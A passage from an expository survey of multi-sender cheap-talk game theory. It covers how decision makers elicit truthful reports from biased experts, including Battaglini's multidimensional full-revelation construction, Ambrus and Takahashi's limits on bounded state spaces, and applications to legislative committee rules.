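For example, suppose the decision maker wants to fund a project if the state is 0 or higher. One expert always opposes it and the other always supports it. Getting his way is worth 1 to each expert, and lying reduces his payoff by the size of the lie. The opponent speaks first and reports −0.3. The decision maker then funds the project only if the supporter reports at least 0.7. If the state really is −0.3, the supporter would have to exaggerate by 1, which would cancel out his gain from the project. If the state is 0.2 and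 the opponent has lied, the supporter needs to exaggerate by only 0.5, so he does, and the opponent gains nothing by lying. Both therefore tell the truth.

Like the self-serving test, this rule discounts any claim that the second speaker would have made anyway, but it also relies on the cost of lying. Vaccari shows that when lying is costless and there are only two options, no arrangement of speakers gets everyone the outcome they would have had if the decision maker knew the state. When lying is costly, the only simple arrangement that achieves this and still works if the experts discuss their plans beforehand is to hear two opposed experts in public, one after the other, with no need for a rebuttal.

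### When a second opinion costs something

So far the decision-maker has heard both experts for free. Patients and people reading product reviews often stop after one opinion if it seems good enough. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, studies how stopping early affects the advice. Each expert knows the state and is either unbiased or wants the action to be as high as possible, and the decision-maker can't tell which. She pays for each consultation and cannot commit in advance to stopping. The experts do not hear one another, so the sequence differs from Krishna and Morgan's.

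His simplest example has three equally likely states, −1, 0 and 1. Suppose each expert is unbiased with probability 0.9, and ignore the cost of consulting them. A lone expert reports the state if unbiased and always says "high" if biased. The decision maker's expected loss is then 0.142.

With two experts, she will ask the second whenever the first says "high". If a biased expert says "high" when the state is low, the second expert will probably expose him. He does better to say "medium", which only an unbiased expert was supposed to say, so she believes him and doesn't ask the second. The three-way report is therefore no longer credible. In the remaining equilibrium, unbiased experts distinguish only the low state from the other two, and her loss rises to 0.174. At a probability of 0.8, however, two experts are better than one.

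Making the experts more trustworthy can also hurt the decision maker. When the state can be any number between 0 and 1 and there are two experts, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if N is at most 2/β, where β is the probability that an expert is unbiased. As β passes 2/3, the maximum number of intervals drops from three to two, and her expected loss jumps from about 0.026 to 0.033. Lowering the cost of consultation can hurt her as well, because a moderate cost stops her from seeking a second opinion that would make the first one vaguer. These comparisons use the best equilibrium within the classes that Thordal-Le Quement studies, and better equilibria may exist outside those classes.

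If reading were free, all the experts could report the exact state, and the decision maker could read every report and choose 0 whenever two of them differed. If reading has even a tiny cost, she stops after the first exact report because she expects the rest to match it. A biased expert whose report she reads first can then lie safely.

Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura (2025), in *Sequential Cheap Talk Consultation and the Optimal Ordering of Experts*, ask how a review website should order reports for such a reader. The website knows how likely each reviewer is to be unbiased, while the reader knows only the overall mix. The reviewers all write their reports at the same time, but the reader reads them one at a time. Biased reviewers always want the reader to think as highly of the product as possible.

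They propose randomising the order. A biased reviewer who knows that he comes first is strongly tempted to give the second-highest rating, which makes him look honest and stops the reader from reading further. The last reviewer has no such temptation, but only one reviewer can be last. A random order leaves each reviewer unsure whether anyone will contradict him.

When two reviewers are each unbiased with probability 0.6 and post their ratings in a fixed order, the reader can distinguish only two intervals of quality, with an expected loss of about 0.037. If the website tosses a coin to decide who goes first, the reader can distinguish three intervals, and the expected loss falls to about 0.031.

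When reviewers differ in reliability, the website should randomise their order so that the more reliable ones come first more often, but not always. It should avoid telling readers who is reliable, because they would then read the most reliable reviewer first and undo the randomisation. If the website has to use a fixed order, it should start with the most reliable reviewer.

Removing the reviewers who are most likely to be biased can help or hurt. It lowers the chance that the reader meets at least one honest report, because even a suspect reviewer might be honest. But it also leaves fewer people to contradict the remaining reviewers, which makes a biased reviewer less tempted to stop the search early and can allow more detailed ratings. Le Quement and colleagues find numerical cases in which each effect is larger. They have not tested the model on real reviewers, but they suggest experiments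 to see whether people distort their reports to stop a reader from looking further.

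## Two experts who report at the same time, 2001–2002

In Krishna and Morgan's sequential game, two experts who both want higher actions cannot fully reveal the state, because the second hears the first exaggerate and prefers to go along with it. If each instead reports without hearing the other, an expert considering a lie must expect his colleague to report the true state, so the decision-maker will see two different numbers.

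Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, suggests that simultaneous reporting is the more common situation, since policy makers do not usually disclose what their experts tell them. The final version of the paper, published in 2002, mainly covers decisions that involve several issues, but it also establishes when two experts can reveal everything about a single issue.

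### Biases in the same direction

The two experts with biases of 1/40 and 1/9 left the decision-maker with an expected loss of 0.025 when they spoke in turn. Now they report at the same time, and she follows the lower report. If the state is 0.4 and one expert reports 0.4, the other can't raise the action by reporting a higher number. He can lower it by reporting a lower one, but he wants it higher. Neither gains by lying, so she learns the exact state and her loss falls to zero. This works for biases of any size, as long as both are upward. If both experts want lower actions, she follows the higher report.

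The off-path belief behind this rule is plausible because both experts have a motive to exaggerate and neither has a motive to understate. After reports of 0.4 and 0.6, she concludes that the state is 0.4 and that the expert who reported 0.6 exaggerated.

A different weakness of the rule is that an expert does just as well by exaggerating as by reporting honestly. Suppose the state is 0.4 and both experts report 0.425. The decision maker chooses 0.425, which is the first expert's ideal and better than 0.4 for the second. As long as she takes the lower report literally, neither expert has a reason to report the truth instead. Battaglini points out that experts who met beforehand could agree to shade their reports this way and would lose nothing by it.

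### Biases in opposite directions

The lower-report rule fails if one of the experts wants lower actions, since he would always report a low number. When the reports are inconsistent, the decision-maker needs a response that leaves neither expert better off if he was the one who lied. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) state this condition in general form in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, and checking it on a single issue takes only simple arithmetic.

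Call the expert with the positive bias b₁ the upward expert and the one with the negative bias b₂ the downward expert. Suppose the upward expert reports m₁, the downward expert reports m₂, and the two numbers differ. Her response has to deter a lie in either of two cases:

- The state is m₂ and the upward expert lied. His favourite action is m₂ + b₁, so he gains from any action between m₂ and m₂ + 2b₁.
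- The state is m₁ and the downward expert lied. He gains from any action between m₁ − 2|b₂| and m₁.

She must therefore choose an action between 0 and 1 that is outside both ranges. If she can do this for every pair of reports, honest reporting is an equilibrium. If there is even one pair for which she can't, one of the experts will lie in one of those two states.

The problem is easy when the upward expert gives the lower report. Any action between the two reports is then outside both ranges, so the decision maker can choose the midpoint.

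When the upward expert gives the higher report, consider the two most extreme actions. Choosing 0 always deters the upward expert, and it also deters the downward expert if m₁ is at least 2|b₂|, because 0 is then too low even for him. Choosing 1 always deters the downward expert, and it also deters the upward expert if m₂ is at most 1 − 2b₁. Both extremes fail only if

1 − 2b₁ < m₂ < m₁ < 2|b₂|

For reports like these, the two ranges overlap and cover everything from 0 to 1, so no intermediate action works either. Such reports exist only if 1 − 2b₁ is less than 2|b₂|. Full revelation is therefore possible exactly when

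|b₁| + |b₂| ≤ 1/2

Battaglini proved this for states between −W and W, where the two biases together must not exceed W. He also showed that reporting in code instead of naming the state does not relax this limit, because any fully revealing equilibrium in code has an equivalent in which both experts report honestly. The derivation does not use the assumption that all states are equally likely, so only the biases and the ends of the range matter.

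The limit is the same as for experts who speak in turn with a round of rebuttal, and two experts with biases of −0.3 and 0.3 exceed it. Suppose the upward expert reports 0.55 and the downward expert reports 0.45. The upward expert gains from any action above 0.45 if the state is really 0.45, and the downward expert gains from any action below 0.55 if it is really 0.55, so every action would reward one of the two possible lies. Ambrus and Takahashi show that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker's action is then wrong by more than some fixed amount throughout a range of states around 0.45 or throughout one around 0.55.

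### Reports of 0.6 and 0.5

The absolute values of the biases 1/12 and −1/12 add up to 1/6, which is well within the limit for full revelation. But full revelation also depends on what the decision maker would do if the upward-biased expert reported 0.6 and the downward-biased expert reported 0.5.

If the state is 0.5, the upward expert has lied. He would like an action of 0.583 and gains from any action between 0.5 and 0.667. If the state is 0.6, the downward expert has lied. He would like 0.517 and gains from any action between 0.433 and 0.6. The decision-maker must therefore avoid every action between 0.433 and 0.667.

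That rules out all the obvious responses. If she trusts the lower report and chooses 0.5, the downward expert would report 0.5 when the state is 0.6. If she trusts the higher report and chooses 0.6, the upward expert would report 0.6 when the state is 0.5. If she chooses the midpoint, 0.55, either expert would gain by lying.

She has to choose 0.433 or less, or 0.667 or more, although both reports lie between these numbers. She could justify 0.433 by believing that it is the state, but then the downward expert, who wants lower actions, has overstated the state by 0.067. To justify 0.667, she could believe that the upward expert has understated it by the same amount. The most natural reading is that each expert has distorted his report in his own favour and the state is somewhere between the two reports, but she can't act on that reading without removing the experts' reason to be honest.

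The difficulty arises only when the reports are close. If the upward expert's report is higher by 1/6 or more, the decision maker can safely believe either one, because the gap is too large for a liar to gain from it. But if the reports are 0.51 and 0.50, she has to choose an action of 0.343 or less, or 0.667 or more. A disagreement of 0.01 therefore has to move the action by about 0.16, and honest mistakes would produce disagreements this small.

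Battaglini calls equilibria built on such responses "just a theoretical possibility" and does not claim that any is plausible. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, likewise say that two experts with identical information are enough for full disclosure, but warn that such results may not be robust.

### Do restrictive rules still inform better?

Gilligan and Krehbiel argued that a legislature learns more from a divided committee if it gives up its right to amend the committee's bill. Their result assumed that, under the open rule, the floor chooses 1/2 whenever the two reports disagree. Krishna and Morgan let the floor's response depend on the exact pair of reports, as in the construction above, and obtained full revelation under the open rule. For two members with biases b and −b, Battaglini and colleagues give the limit as b = 1/4, which is the same condition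 on the sum.

Krishna and Morgan reached different conclusions for the two types of committee:

- For a mixed committee, whose members have opposing biases, full efficiency is possible under the open rule and under the modified rule. It is never possible under the closed rule.
- For a uniform committee, whose members all want the same thing and which therefore acts as a single expert, no rule gives full efficiency. The closed rule informs the floor better than the open rule, and this gain outweighs the cost of policies that favour the committee, however extreme the committee is.

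The case for restrictive rules thus became stronger for uniform committees, since Gilligan and Krehbiel had found that a floor facing an extreme committee does better if it keeps its right to amend, but that case no longer followed from the model for mixed committees.

The same test for liars shows why the closed rule fails. Suppose b is 1/12 and the status quo is 0.5. The upward member proposes 0.55, while the downward member sends the message he would send if the state were 0.5. The floor can only pass the bill or keep the status quo. If it passes the bill, the upward member would propose 0.55 even when the state is 0.5. If it keeps the status quo, the downward member would send the same message even when the state is 0.55. Under the open rule, the floor could deter both members by choosing 0.35, but the closed rule doesn't allow that choice.

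Under the modified rule, a second bill can provide the missing deterrent. For example, in state 0.5 the upward member could propose 0.5 and the downward member 0.667. The floor infers from the two bills that the state is 0.5 and passes the first. If the upward member proposed 0.58 instead, the floor could pass the 0.667 bill, which the upward member likes no better than 0.5. If the downward member proposed something slightly below 0.5, the floor would ignore it as self-serving. This works for states up to 5/6, but it requires the member who wants less spending to propose more than even his opponent would like.

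Krishna and Morgan also found a better equilibrium under the closed rule than Gilligan and Krehbiel had. The floor gets exactly the policy it wants whenever the state is more than 2b from the status quo. When the state is between b and 2b away, the proposer offers a compromise, and when the state is within b, the status quo stays in place. Policy no longer leans towards the proposer on average, and the expected loss is 4b³/3.

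| Two opposed members | Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Open rule, b = 1/12 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Closed rule, b = 1/12 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| Open rule, b = 0.15 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Closed rule, b = 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.0045 |

At b = 0.15, the choice of equilibrium reverses the ranking of the rules, although the model is the same.

Krehbiel replied in 2001 that the new results for uniform committees hardly changed what researchers should expect to find in Congress. He concentrated on mixed committees, arguing that members' signalling in the key equilibrium is less plausible than in the earlier models, and that the result conflicts with the evidence that more varied committees tend to get more restrictive rules. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria, the floor switches from the open to the closed rule as b rises past 1/8, which fits this pattern.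 In Krishna and Morgan's, the floor has no reason to restrict amendments at any b up to 1/4.

Krishna and Morgan are right on the logic. Gilligan and Krehbiel had compared one equilibrium under each rule, so a better equilibrium under the open rule is enough to show that restrictive rules do not always have an advantage in the model. Krehbiel's doubts about plausibility are also well founded, as the reports of 0.6 and 0.5 show. But the model he defends also relies on an odd belief, since the floor ignores even reports that nearly agree. His version has the advantage of simplicity. Legislators can easily learn to ignore a committee that contradicts itself, but it is hard to learn a response that depends on the exact size of each disagreement and each bias, especially if disagreements never happen.

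The evidence on rules supports Krehbiel less strongly, because party leaders may have other reasons to restrict amendments. A sharper test is whether the floor does worse under the open rule as members become more extreme. It does in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, but in Krishna and Morgan's the floor's loss stays at zero.

### Experts who choose what to learn

In all these models the experts already know the state. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021), the experts choose what to investigate. Two experts with the same preferences each choose a study, and everyone sees both choices. Each expert then privately learns his study's result and reports it to the decision-maker without hearing the other's report.

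An expert who could commit to reporting his result honestly would choose the study that moved the decision maker's decisions most in his favour. Atakan and colleagues prove that two experts can get the same payoff as this expert even if they can't commit. Both choose that study and report its result truthfully.

The experts make themselves easy to check by choosing the same study. A mismatch between their reports then proves that at least one of them lied, though not who, whereas two honest experts running independent studies could get different results. After a mismatch, the decision-maker needs a single action that makes an expert worse off than honesty would, whatever the true result was. Atakan and colleagues' main technical step is to prove that such an action always exists for the study the experts like best, though it may not exist for other studies.

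In their example, the state is either 0 or 1, and 1 has an initial probability of 45%. The study the experts like best changes this to 30% or 60%, with equal chances. The decision-maker takes one action at 30% and another at 60%. At each probability, the experts would prefer the action she takes at the other, so a lone expert would misreport. When two reports conflict, she puts the probability at 40% and randomises between two other actions. Whichever result the experts saw, they like this less than the action an honest report leads to.

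This belief is much easier to defend than the ones needed after reports of 0.6 and 0.5. She would hold a probability of 40% if she thought the true result was the low one with probability 2/3 and the high one with probability 1/3. Atakan and colleagues show that, if the experts choose from a finite list of studies that includes their favourite, she never has to believe a result that neither of them reported. By contrast, when the experts have opposing biases of 1/12 and report 0.5 and 0.6, believing any weighted average of the two reports would reward an expert for lying.

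Even if the experts report the study's result honestly, she may not learn the state. In the example, they could have chosen a study that revealed the state, but her best action in each state would be the worst one for them, and nothing could deter them from lying. They do better by choosing a less informative study and reporting its result truthfully.

With squared losses and biases in the same direction, this conflict over what to learn disappears. Each expert's expected loss equals the decision maker's plus a constant, so he most prefers the study that reveals the exact state. The theorem therefore gives full revelation, as the lower-report rule does.

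In other cases the experts may take the whole benefit. Atakan and colleagues give a second example with the same probabilities, in which the decision-maker has a cautious action that is best for her anywhere between 30% and 60%. The experts' favourite study moves the probability to exactly 30% or 60%, where she is indifferent between the cautious action and the one they want. She does what they want and is no better off than if she had never consulted them. In another equilibrium of the same game, the experts choose a study that moves the probability to 20% or 80%, and she gains. Atakan and colleagues prove that, if none of her actions is redundant, there is an equilibrium that benefits her for almost every initial belief at which the experts would gain from the power to commit. The experts, however, can do no better than in the equilibrium where they choose their favourite study.

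## Several issues at once: Battaglini's full-revelation result, 2002

On a single issue, a decision-maker can keep two opposed experts honest only by reacting strangely when their reports differ, and even that fails if their biases add up to more than half the range of states. Battaglini showed in 2002 that both problems can disappear when the decision covers more than one issue. Two experts can then reveal everything they know, however large their biases, and their reports never contradict each other.

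Suppose the decision-maker sets two budgets, in millions, for roads and for flood defences. The state is now a pair of numbers. In state (3, 5), she would spend 3 on roads and 5 on flood defences if she knew the state. Each bias is also a pair. An expert with bias (1, 0) wants 1 more for roads than she does and agrees with her about flood defences. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that person prefers.

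The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The state can be any pair of numbers, including negative and very large ones.
- Both experts know the state exactly.
- Everyone knows both biases, which are the same in every state.
- The experts report at the same time, without hearing each other.

Given these, full revelation is possible whenever the two biases are not parallel, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other.

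### The easy case

In the simplest case, the experts' biases are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first expert wants too much spent on roads, the second wants too much spent on flood defences, and neither is biased about the other budget. The decision-maker takes the flood figure from the first expert and the roads figure from the second. Each expert can affect only the budget he is unbiased about, and he wants her to get that one right.

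Battaglini's motivating example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House. By Austen-Smith's account, supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment, while opponents talked about jobs in the car industry. The lobbies were biased on different issues, but in Battaglini's construction the House would believe environmentalists about jobs and car makers about health, the reverse of what each side testified about.

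### Biases (1, 0) and (1, 1)

Now suppose expert 1 has bias (1, 0) and expert 2 has bias (1, 1), so expert 2 wants 1 more for each budget. The state is (3, 5).

Asking each expert for one budget, as before, no longer works. Expert 1 will honestly report the flood budget as 5, but expert 2 will say 4 for roads, because he wants 1 more than she does. If she subtracts 1 from his figure, he will say 5 instead. Swapping the questions is worse, because expert 1 then exaggerates the roads budget and expert 2 exaggerates the flood budget.

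Expert 2 does agree with her about something, though. He wants the same increase in both budgets, so he has no quarrel with how she would divide any given total. She can use this if someone else determines the total:

1. Expert 1 reports the total, 8.
2. Expert 2 reports the roads budget, 3.
3. She spends 3 on roads and the remaining 5 on flood defences.

Expert 1 would like to raise only the roads budget, which would give (4, 5). But she will spend 3 on roads whatever he says, so his report changes only the flood budget. He does best by telling the truth, because if he reports 9, she chooses (3, 6) and his loss rises from 1 to 2.

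Expert 2 would like (4, 6), but she will spend 8 in total whatever he says. If he reports 4 for roads, she chooses (4, 4), and his loss rises from 2 to 4. A smaller exaggeration also hurts him, since a report of 3.5 leads to (3.5, 4.5) and a loss of 2.5.

Both experts are biased on the questions they answer. Expert 1 would like a total of 9, and expert 2 would like 4 for roads. Each would exaggerate if the decision maker had only his answer, but the other expert's answer makes exaggeration unattractive.

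### The proof

The same argument works for any two biases b₁ and b₂ that are not parallel. The dot product u·v of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching components, and it is zero when the vectors are at right angles.

Expert 1 reports m₁ = θ·b₂, which measures the state along expert 2's bias. Expert 2 reports m₂ = θ·b₁, which measures it along expert 1's. In the example these are 3 + 5 = 8 and 3. The decision-maker chooses the action y that solves

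y·b₂ = m₁ and y·b₁ = m₂

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Since the biases are not parallel, there is exactly one solution, which is θ if both experts are honest.

Suppose expert 2 is honest and expert 1 considers a lie that would move the action from θ to θ + v. Expert 2's report guarantees that y·b₁ still equals θ·b₁, so v·b₁ = 0. Expert 1 can therefore move the action only at right angles to his own bias. His ideal action is θ + b₁, so his loss is

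|v − b₁|² = |v|² − 2v·b₁ + |b₁|² = |v|² + |b₁|²

This is smallest when v = 0, so he tells the truth. The same calculation applies to expert 2. The size of the bias enters only through |b₁|², which the expert cannot change, so experts with biases of (100, 0) and (100, 100) would be just as honest.

The construction is easy to get backwards. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, has each expert report the part of the state at right angles to his own bias. This is equivalent to Battaglini's construction if the biases are at right angles to each other, but it fails in the example. Expert 1 would report the flood budget, 5, and expert 2 would report that flood defences need 2 more than roads. If expert 1 reported 5.5 instead, the decision maker would keep the gap of 2 and choose (3.5, 5.5), which expert 1 prefers to (3, 5).

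### Why the reports cannot conflict

In this construction, every pair of numbers describes a possible state. If expert 1 reports 20 and expert 2 reports 3, the decision-maker concludes that the state is (3, 17). She never has to interpret inconsistent reports, so this equilibrium, unlike those on a single issue, does not depend on off-path beliefs.

Small errors also have small effects here. If expert 1 reports 8.1 by mistake, the flood budget rises by 0.1. Battaglini uses this property to show that the equilibrium still holds if there is a small chance that an expert has observed the wrong state.

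The decision-maker cannot catch a liar, because the experts report different quantities and she cannot check one report against the other. Each expert reports the one quantity that the other would want to distort. If she is wrong about the direction of an expert's bias, she will ask the wrong questions, and the answers will not reveal her mistake.

The theorem holds for any angle above zero between the biases, but when the angle is small, small errors in the reports lead to large errors in the decision. If expert 2's bias were (1, 0.01), expert 1 would report the roads budget plus a hundredth of the flood budget. The decision-maker would subtract expert 2's figure for roads and multiply the remainder by 100, so an error of 0.01 in either report would move the flood budget by 1. When the biases are exactly parallel, both experts report on the same line, so she cannot solve for the state and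 faces the one-dimensional problem along that line.

### Deals between the experts, and speaking in turn

Both experts in the example would prefer (4, 5.5) to (3, 5), but an informal agreement to report 9.5 and 4 would not hold. If expert 1 expects a report of 4, he does better to say 9, which gets him exactly what he wants, (4, 5). If expert 2 expects a report of 9, he does better to say 3.5. Each further adjustment brings them closer to 8 and 3, the only reports that neither wants to change. Battaglini proves that, with squared losses, the experts never have another equilibrium to coordinate on, so they would need a binding agreement to mislead the decision maker. The lower-report rule for a single issue did not protect her in this way.

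The experts must still report without hearing each other. Suppose expert 1 speaks first and says that the total is 9. Expert 2 now knows that the decision maker will spend 9, and the best division for him is (3.5, 5.5). Both experts prefer this to (3, 5), so expert 1 lies. Battaglini shows that the construction still works when the experts speak in turn if their biases are at right angles, because the second expert's best reply to a lie then does not benefit the first.

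### Other payoffs and more issues

Squared losses simplify the proof, but the result does not require them. For other payoffs, Battaglini replaces each bias with the direction in which the expert would most like to move the action from the decision-maker's preferred one. This direction is the gradient of the expert's payoff at that point. If the expert's payoff is strictly concave, the decision-maker's preferred action is also the expert's best among those reached from it by moving at right angles to the gradient, so the same proof works.

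This direction doesn't have to point towards the expert's ideal action. Suppose expert 2 still wants (4, 6) but cares three times as much about errors in the roads budget. Starting from (3, 5), he would most like to move in the direction (3, 1). If the decision-maker still asked expert 1 for the total, expert 2 would report 3.5 for roads. To remove his reason to lie, she should instead ask expert 1 for three times the roads budget plus the flood budget, which is 14.

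Two experts are also enough when there are three or more issues. Their biases lie in a single plane, where the decision-maker uses the construction above. Both experts agree with her about every direction at right angles to the plane, so she can ask either of them about those directions. In the example, if the decision also covered a schools budget on which neither expert was biased, expert 1 could report the right amount for schools along with the total.

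### Committees of outliers

Battaglini wanted to reconcile the informational theory, which predicts that a floor will avoid outliers, with evidence that many committees are extreme. Even Krehbiel found in 1991 that about a third of committees had a significant ideological bias, including Armed Services and Foreign Affairs. Londregan and Snyder concluded in 1994 that their own findings were inconsistent with models based on committee expertise.

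If legislation covers several issues, a committee member's distance from the floor need not matter. Two extreme members can fully inform the floor as long as their biases point in different directions. Battaglini therefore suggests that researchers look for members whose biases differ in direction, instead of measuring each member's distance from the median. He grants that his argument does not count against the rival distributive theory.

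The argument removes an objection to the informational theory but gives it little new support. It explains why a floor might lose nothing by appointing extremists, but not why it would prefer them to moderates. It also requires two experts with different aims. If all the members of a farm committee want higher farm spending and nothing else, the floor effectively has only one expert.

In the example, expert 1 has complete control over flood spending once expert 2 has reported, and the decision-maker always does what expert 1's report implies. Battaglini draws a lesson from this about committee power. Even if a legislature accepts every proposal from a committee, the committee isn't necessarily in charge, because the legislature may have chosen the committee's jurisdiction so that both like the same proposal best.

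### What one expert can do alone

Expert 1 agrees with the decision-maker about flood defences, so he could report that budget honestly without expert 2 if the two budgets were unrelated. But suppose that places needing more flood defences usually need more roads too. A higher flood figure would then lead her to spend more on roads, so he would exaggerate it. With expert 2 present, her roads budget no longer depends on what expert 1 says.

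A single expert can still say something useful by comparing issues. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, study an expert who is biased upwards by the same amount b on every issue. Suppose there are two issues whose states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expert says only which state is higher. The decision-maker then chooses 2/3 for that issue and 1/3 for the other.

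If θ₁ is the higher state, naming the wrong issue changes the expert's loss by

(2/3)(θ₁ − θ₂)

This is positive, so he tells the truth. The bias cancels out because a lie raises one action only by lowering the other. An expert with a bias of 1/4 or more would reveal nothing if consulted on either issue alone, but he can rank the two honestly whatever his bias.

The ranking lowers the decision-maker's expected loss per issue from 0.083 to 0.056. With N issues and a complete ranking, the loss falls to 1/(6(N+1)). With five issues it is 0.028, the same as her loss on a single issue when the expert has a bias of 1/12. As the number of issues grows, the ranking reveals almost everything, much as a student's rank in a very large class indicates ability well. This depends on the states being independent. For example, an analyst's ranking of a thousand shares shows which will do better than others,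 but not whether the whole market will fall.

The expert may prefer a coarser ranking. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a professor wants jobs for three students, and an employer hires anyone whose expected quality is above 0.6. A full ranking implies expected qualities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so only one student is hired. If the professor names the best two without ranking them against each other, each has an expected quality of 5/8 and both get jobs.

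Rankings become less credible when the expert cares more about one issue than another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that, with two issues and a bias of 1/2 on each, some comparison remains credible as long as neither issue matters to him three times as much as the other. At a bias of 1, the limit falls to 5/3. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, prove that when the conflict is large enough, a single expert can influence the decision only under assumptions that a slight change in the model would break.

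Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, avoid this limit by assuming that the expert's payoff depends on what the decision-maker does but not on the state. One natural example is a seller who wants a sale whatever the product is worth. Suppose he has two products, and that each of them and the buyer's alternative are worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, with all values equally likely. Without advice, the buyer buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the probability rises to 2/3, and both he and the buyer gain.

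Such an expert can make credible comparisons even when he favours one issue heavily. In another of their examples, a news network wants its audience to think that two political scandals are serious, but it gains four times as much from the first. Its audience allows for this:

| Network plays up | Estimate for scandal 1 | Estimate for scandal 2 | Network's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal 1 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 4 × 0.56 + 0.26 = 2.5 |
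| Scandal 2 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 4 × 0.44 + 0.74 = 2.5 |

The network gets the same payoff either way, so it has no reason to lie.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a comparison of this kind always exists if the expert's payoff is continuous. A line through the middle of the set of states divides it in two, and the expert says which side the state is on. If he prefers the estimate for one side, we can rotate the line gradually by 180 degrees. The two sides have then swapped places, so his preference has reversed. He must therefore be indifferent at some angle in between, and the line at that angle gives an equilibrium.

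If his payoff is also linear, as the network's is, he can keep dividing each side in the same way. With two issues he can eventually reveal almost everything along one dimension, and with N issues, along N − 1 dimensions. Only the dimension along which he wants to push the decision remains hidden.

### What the second expert adds

A second expert with a different bias can supply that missing dimension. With both experts, Battaglini's decision-maker only has to solve two equations and doesn't need to know how likely each state is, unlike the network's audience, which needs those probabilities to work out its estimates.

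The experts also have stronger reasons to be honest. The network is indifferent between its two messages, and Wolitzky points out that such an expert might choose what to say based on some trivial private preference. In Battaglini's construction, each expert strictly prefers to tell the truth. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) found in laboratory games based on this construction that two experts convey more information than one does (*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*).

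These advantages depend on the assumption that every pair of reports describes a possible state. If expert 1 reports a total of 8 and expert 2 reports 9 for roads, the decision-maker's equations give a flood budget of −1, which is impossible. Ambrus and Takahashi showed that limits on the possible states can bring the conflict back.

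## Limited choices and the return of the conflict, 2007–2008

Battaglini's construction lets each budget be any number, but real budgets can't be negative, and money spent on one thing is not available for another. In 2008 Ambrus and Takahashi worked out when two experts can still reveal everything if the possible states are limited in such ways.

### Reports that exceed the budget

In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and health. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than she does, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Suppose the budget is 10, health gets the rest after education and the military, and losses depend only on errors in education and military spending. If spending had no limits, she could use Battaglini's construction and ask the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education.

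Suppose the right amounts are 4 for education and 5 for the military, which leaves 1 for health. The left-wing analyst honestly reports 5 for the military, but the right-wing analyst reports 7 for education. These add up to 12, which exceeds the budget of 10, so no possible state fits both reports. The policymaker knows that someone lied but not who, as when two experts disagree about a single issue.

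Here she can simply cut both sums until they fit the budget, say to 6 and 4. The right-wing analyst then gets less for the military if he lied than if he had been honest, and the same is true of the left-wing analyst and education. Neither gains by lying, so both tell the truth. Minimum spending levels would not change this because, as Ambrus and Takahashi note in an earlier draft, the same triangle of possible states would then describe the money left after the minimums are met.

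Cutting both sums works because each analyst wants to take his extra money from health. Now suppose they want to take it from each other. Writing education first and the military second, let the left-wing analyst's bias be (6, −6) and the right-wing analyst's (−1, 2). These biases are not parallel, so without limits Battaglini's theorem would still give full revelation. With limits, suppose each analyst reports both sums, and the left-wing analyst says (1, 9) while the right-wing analyst says (0, 10):

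- If the state is (0, 10), the left-wing analyst lied. He wants (6, 4), and every other way of dividing the budget is closer to that than (0, 10) is. The policymaker can deter him only by choosing (0, 10).
- If the state is (1, 9), the right-wing analyst lied. He wants (0, 11), so he gains if she chooses (0, 10).

No division of the budget deters both of them, so full revelation is impossible.

### The exact condition

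An expert gains from a lie if the resulting action is closer to his ideal than the truth, θ, is. With two issues, the actions he prefers to the truth fill a circle centred on his ideal action, θ + b. The circle's edge passes through θ, so its radius is the length of his bias, b. He is indifferent between θ and the other points on the edge, so the region excludes the edge. Such a region is an open ball, which can have any number of dimensions. With a single issue, it is the interval between θ and θ + 2b.

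Suppose expert 1 reports θ and expert 2 reports a different state, θ′. The decision-maker has to avoid two balls:

- the ball around θ′ + b₁, because the state may be θ′ and expert 1 may have lied
- the ball around θ + b₂, because the state may be θ and expert 2 may have lied

With squared losses, her best action is the average state under her beliefs, so any average of possible states is her best action under some beliefs. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is possible unless, for some pair of states, the two balls together cover all these averages. This extends Battaglini's single-issue test to any number of issues and any set of states.

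The condition does not depend on how likely each state is. Increasing the size of a bias without changing its direction only enlarges the ball, so if full revelation is impossible for one pair of biases, it is also impossible for larger biases in the same directions. If both biases point in exactly the same direction, full revelation is always possible, because she can follow whichever report is lower in that direction.

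Full revelation is possible whenever the lengths of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two possible states. On the line between the two states that are furthest apart, each ball covers a stretch no longer than twice the length of the corresponding bias, so together the balls can't cover the whole line. When the states run from 0 to 1, this gives the familiar limit of 1/2. In the budget example, the states furthest apart are (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the lengths of the biases can add up to about 7.07.

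If the set of states is unbounded, it always meets the test. Even two exactly opposed experts can then reveal everything about a single issue, although the decision-maker may still have to react strangely when their reports differ.

### Discs and squares

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. On a disc of radius 1, full revelation is possible only if the biases point in the same direction or neither is longer than 1.

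Suppose neither bias is longer than 1 and the experts' reports are inconsistent. Let expert 1's ideal be the action he would like best if he were the liar, and draw the diameter of the disc perpendicular to the line from the disc's centre to that ideal. Both ends of the diameter are at least 1 away from the ideal, so neither would reward him for lying. The ends are 2 apart, and the circle of actions that would reward expert 2 for lying is at most 2 wide, so it can't contain both. At least one end therefore deters both experts.

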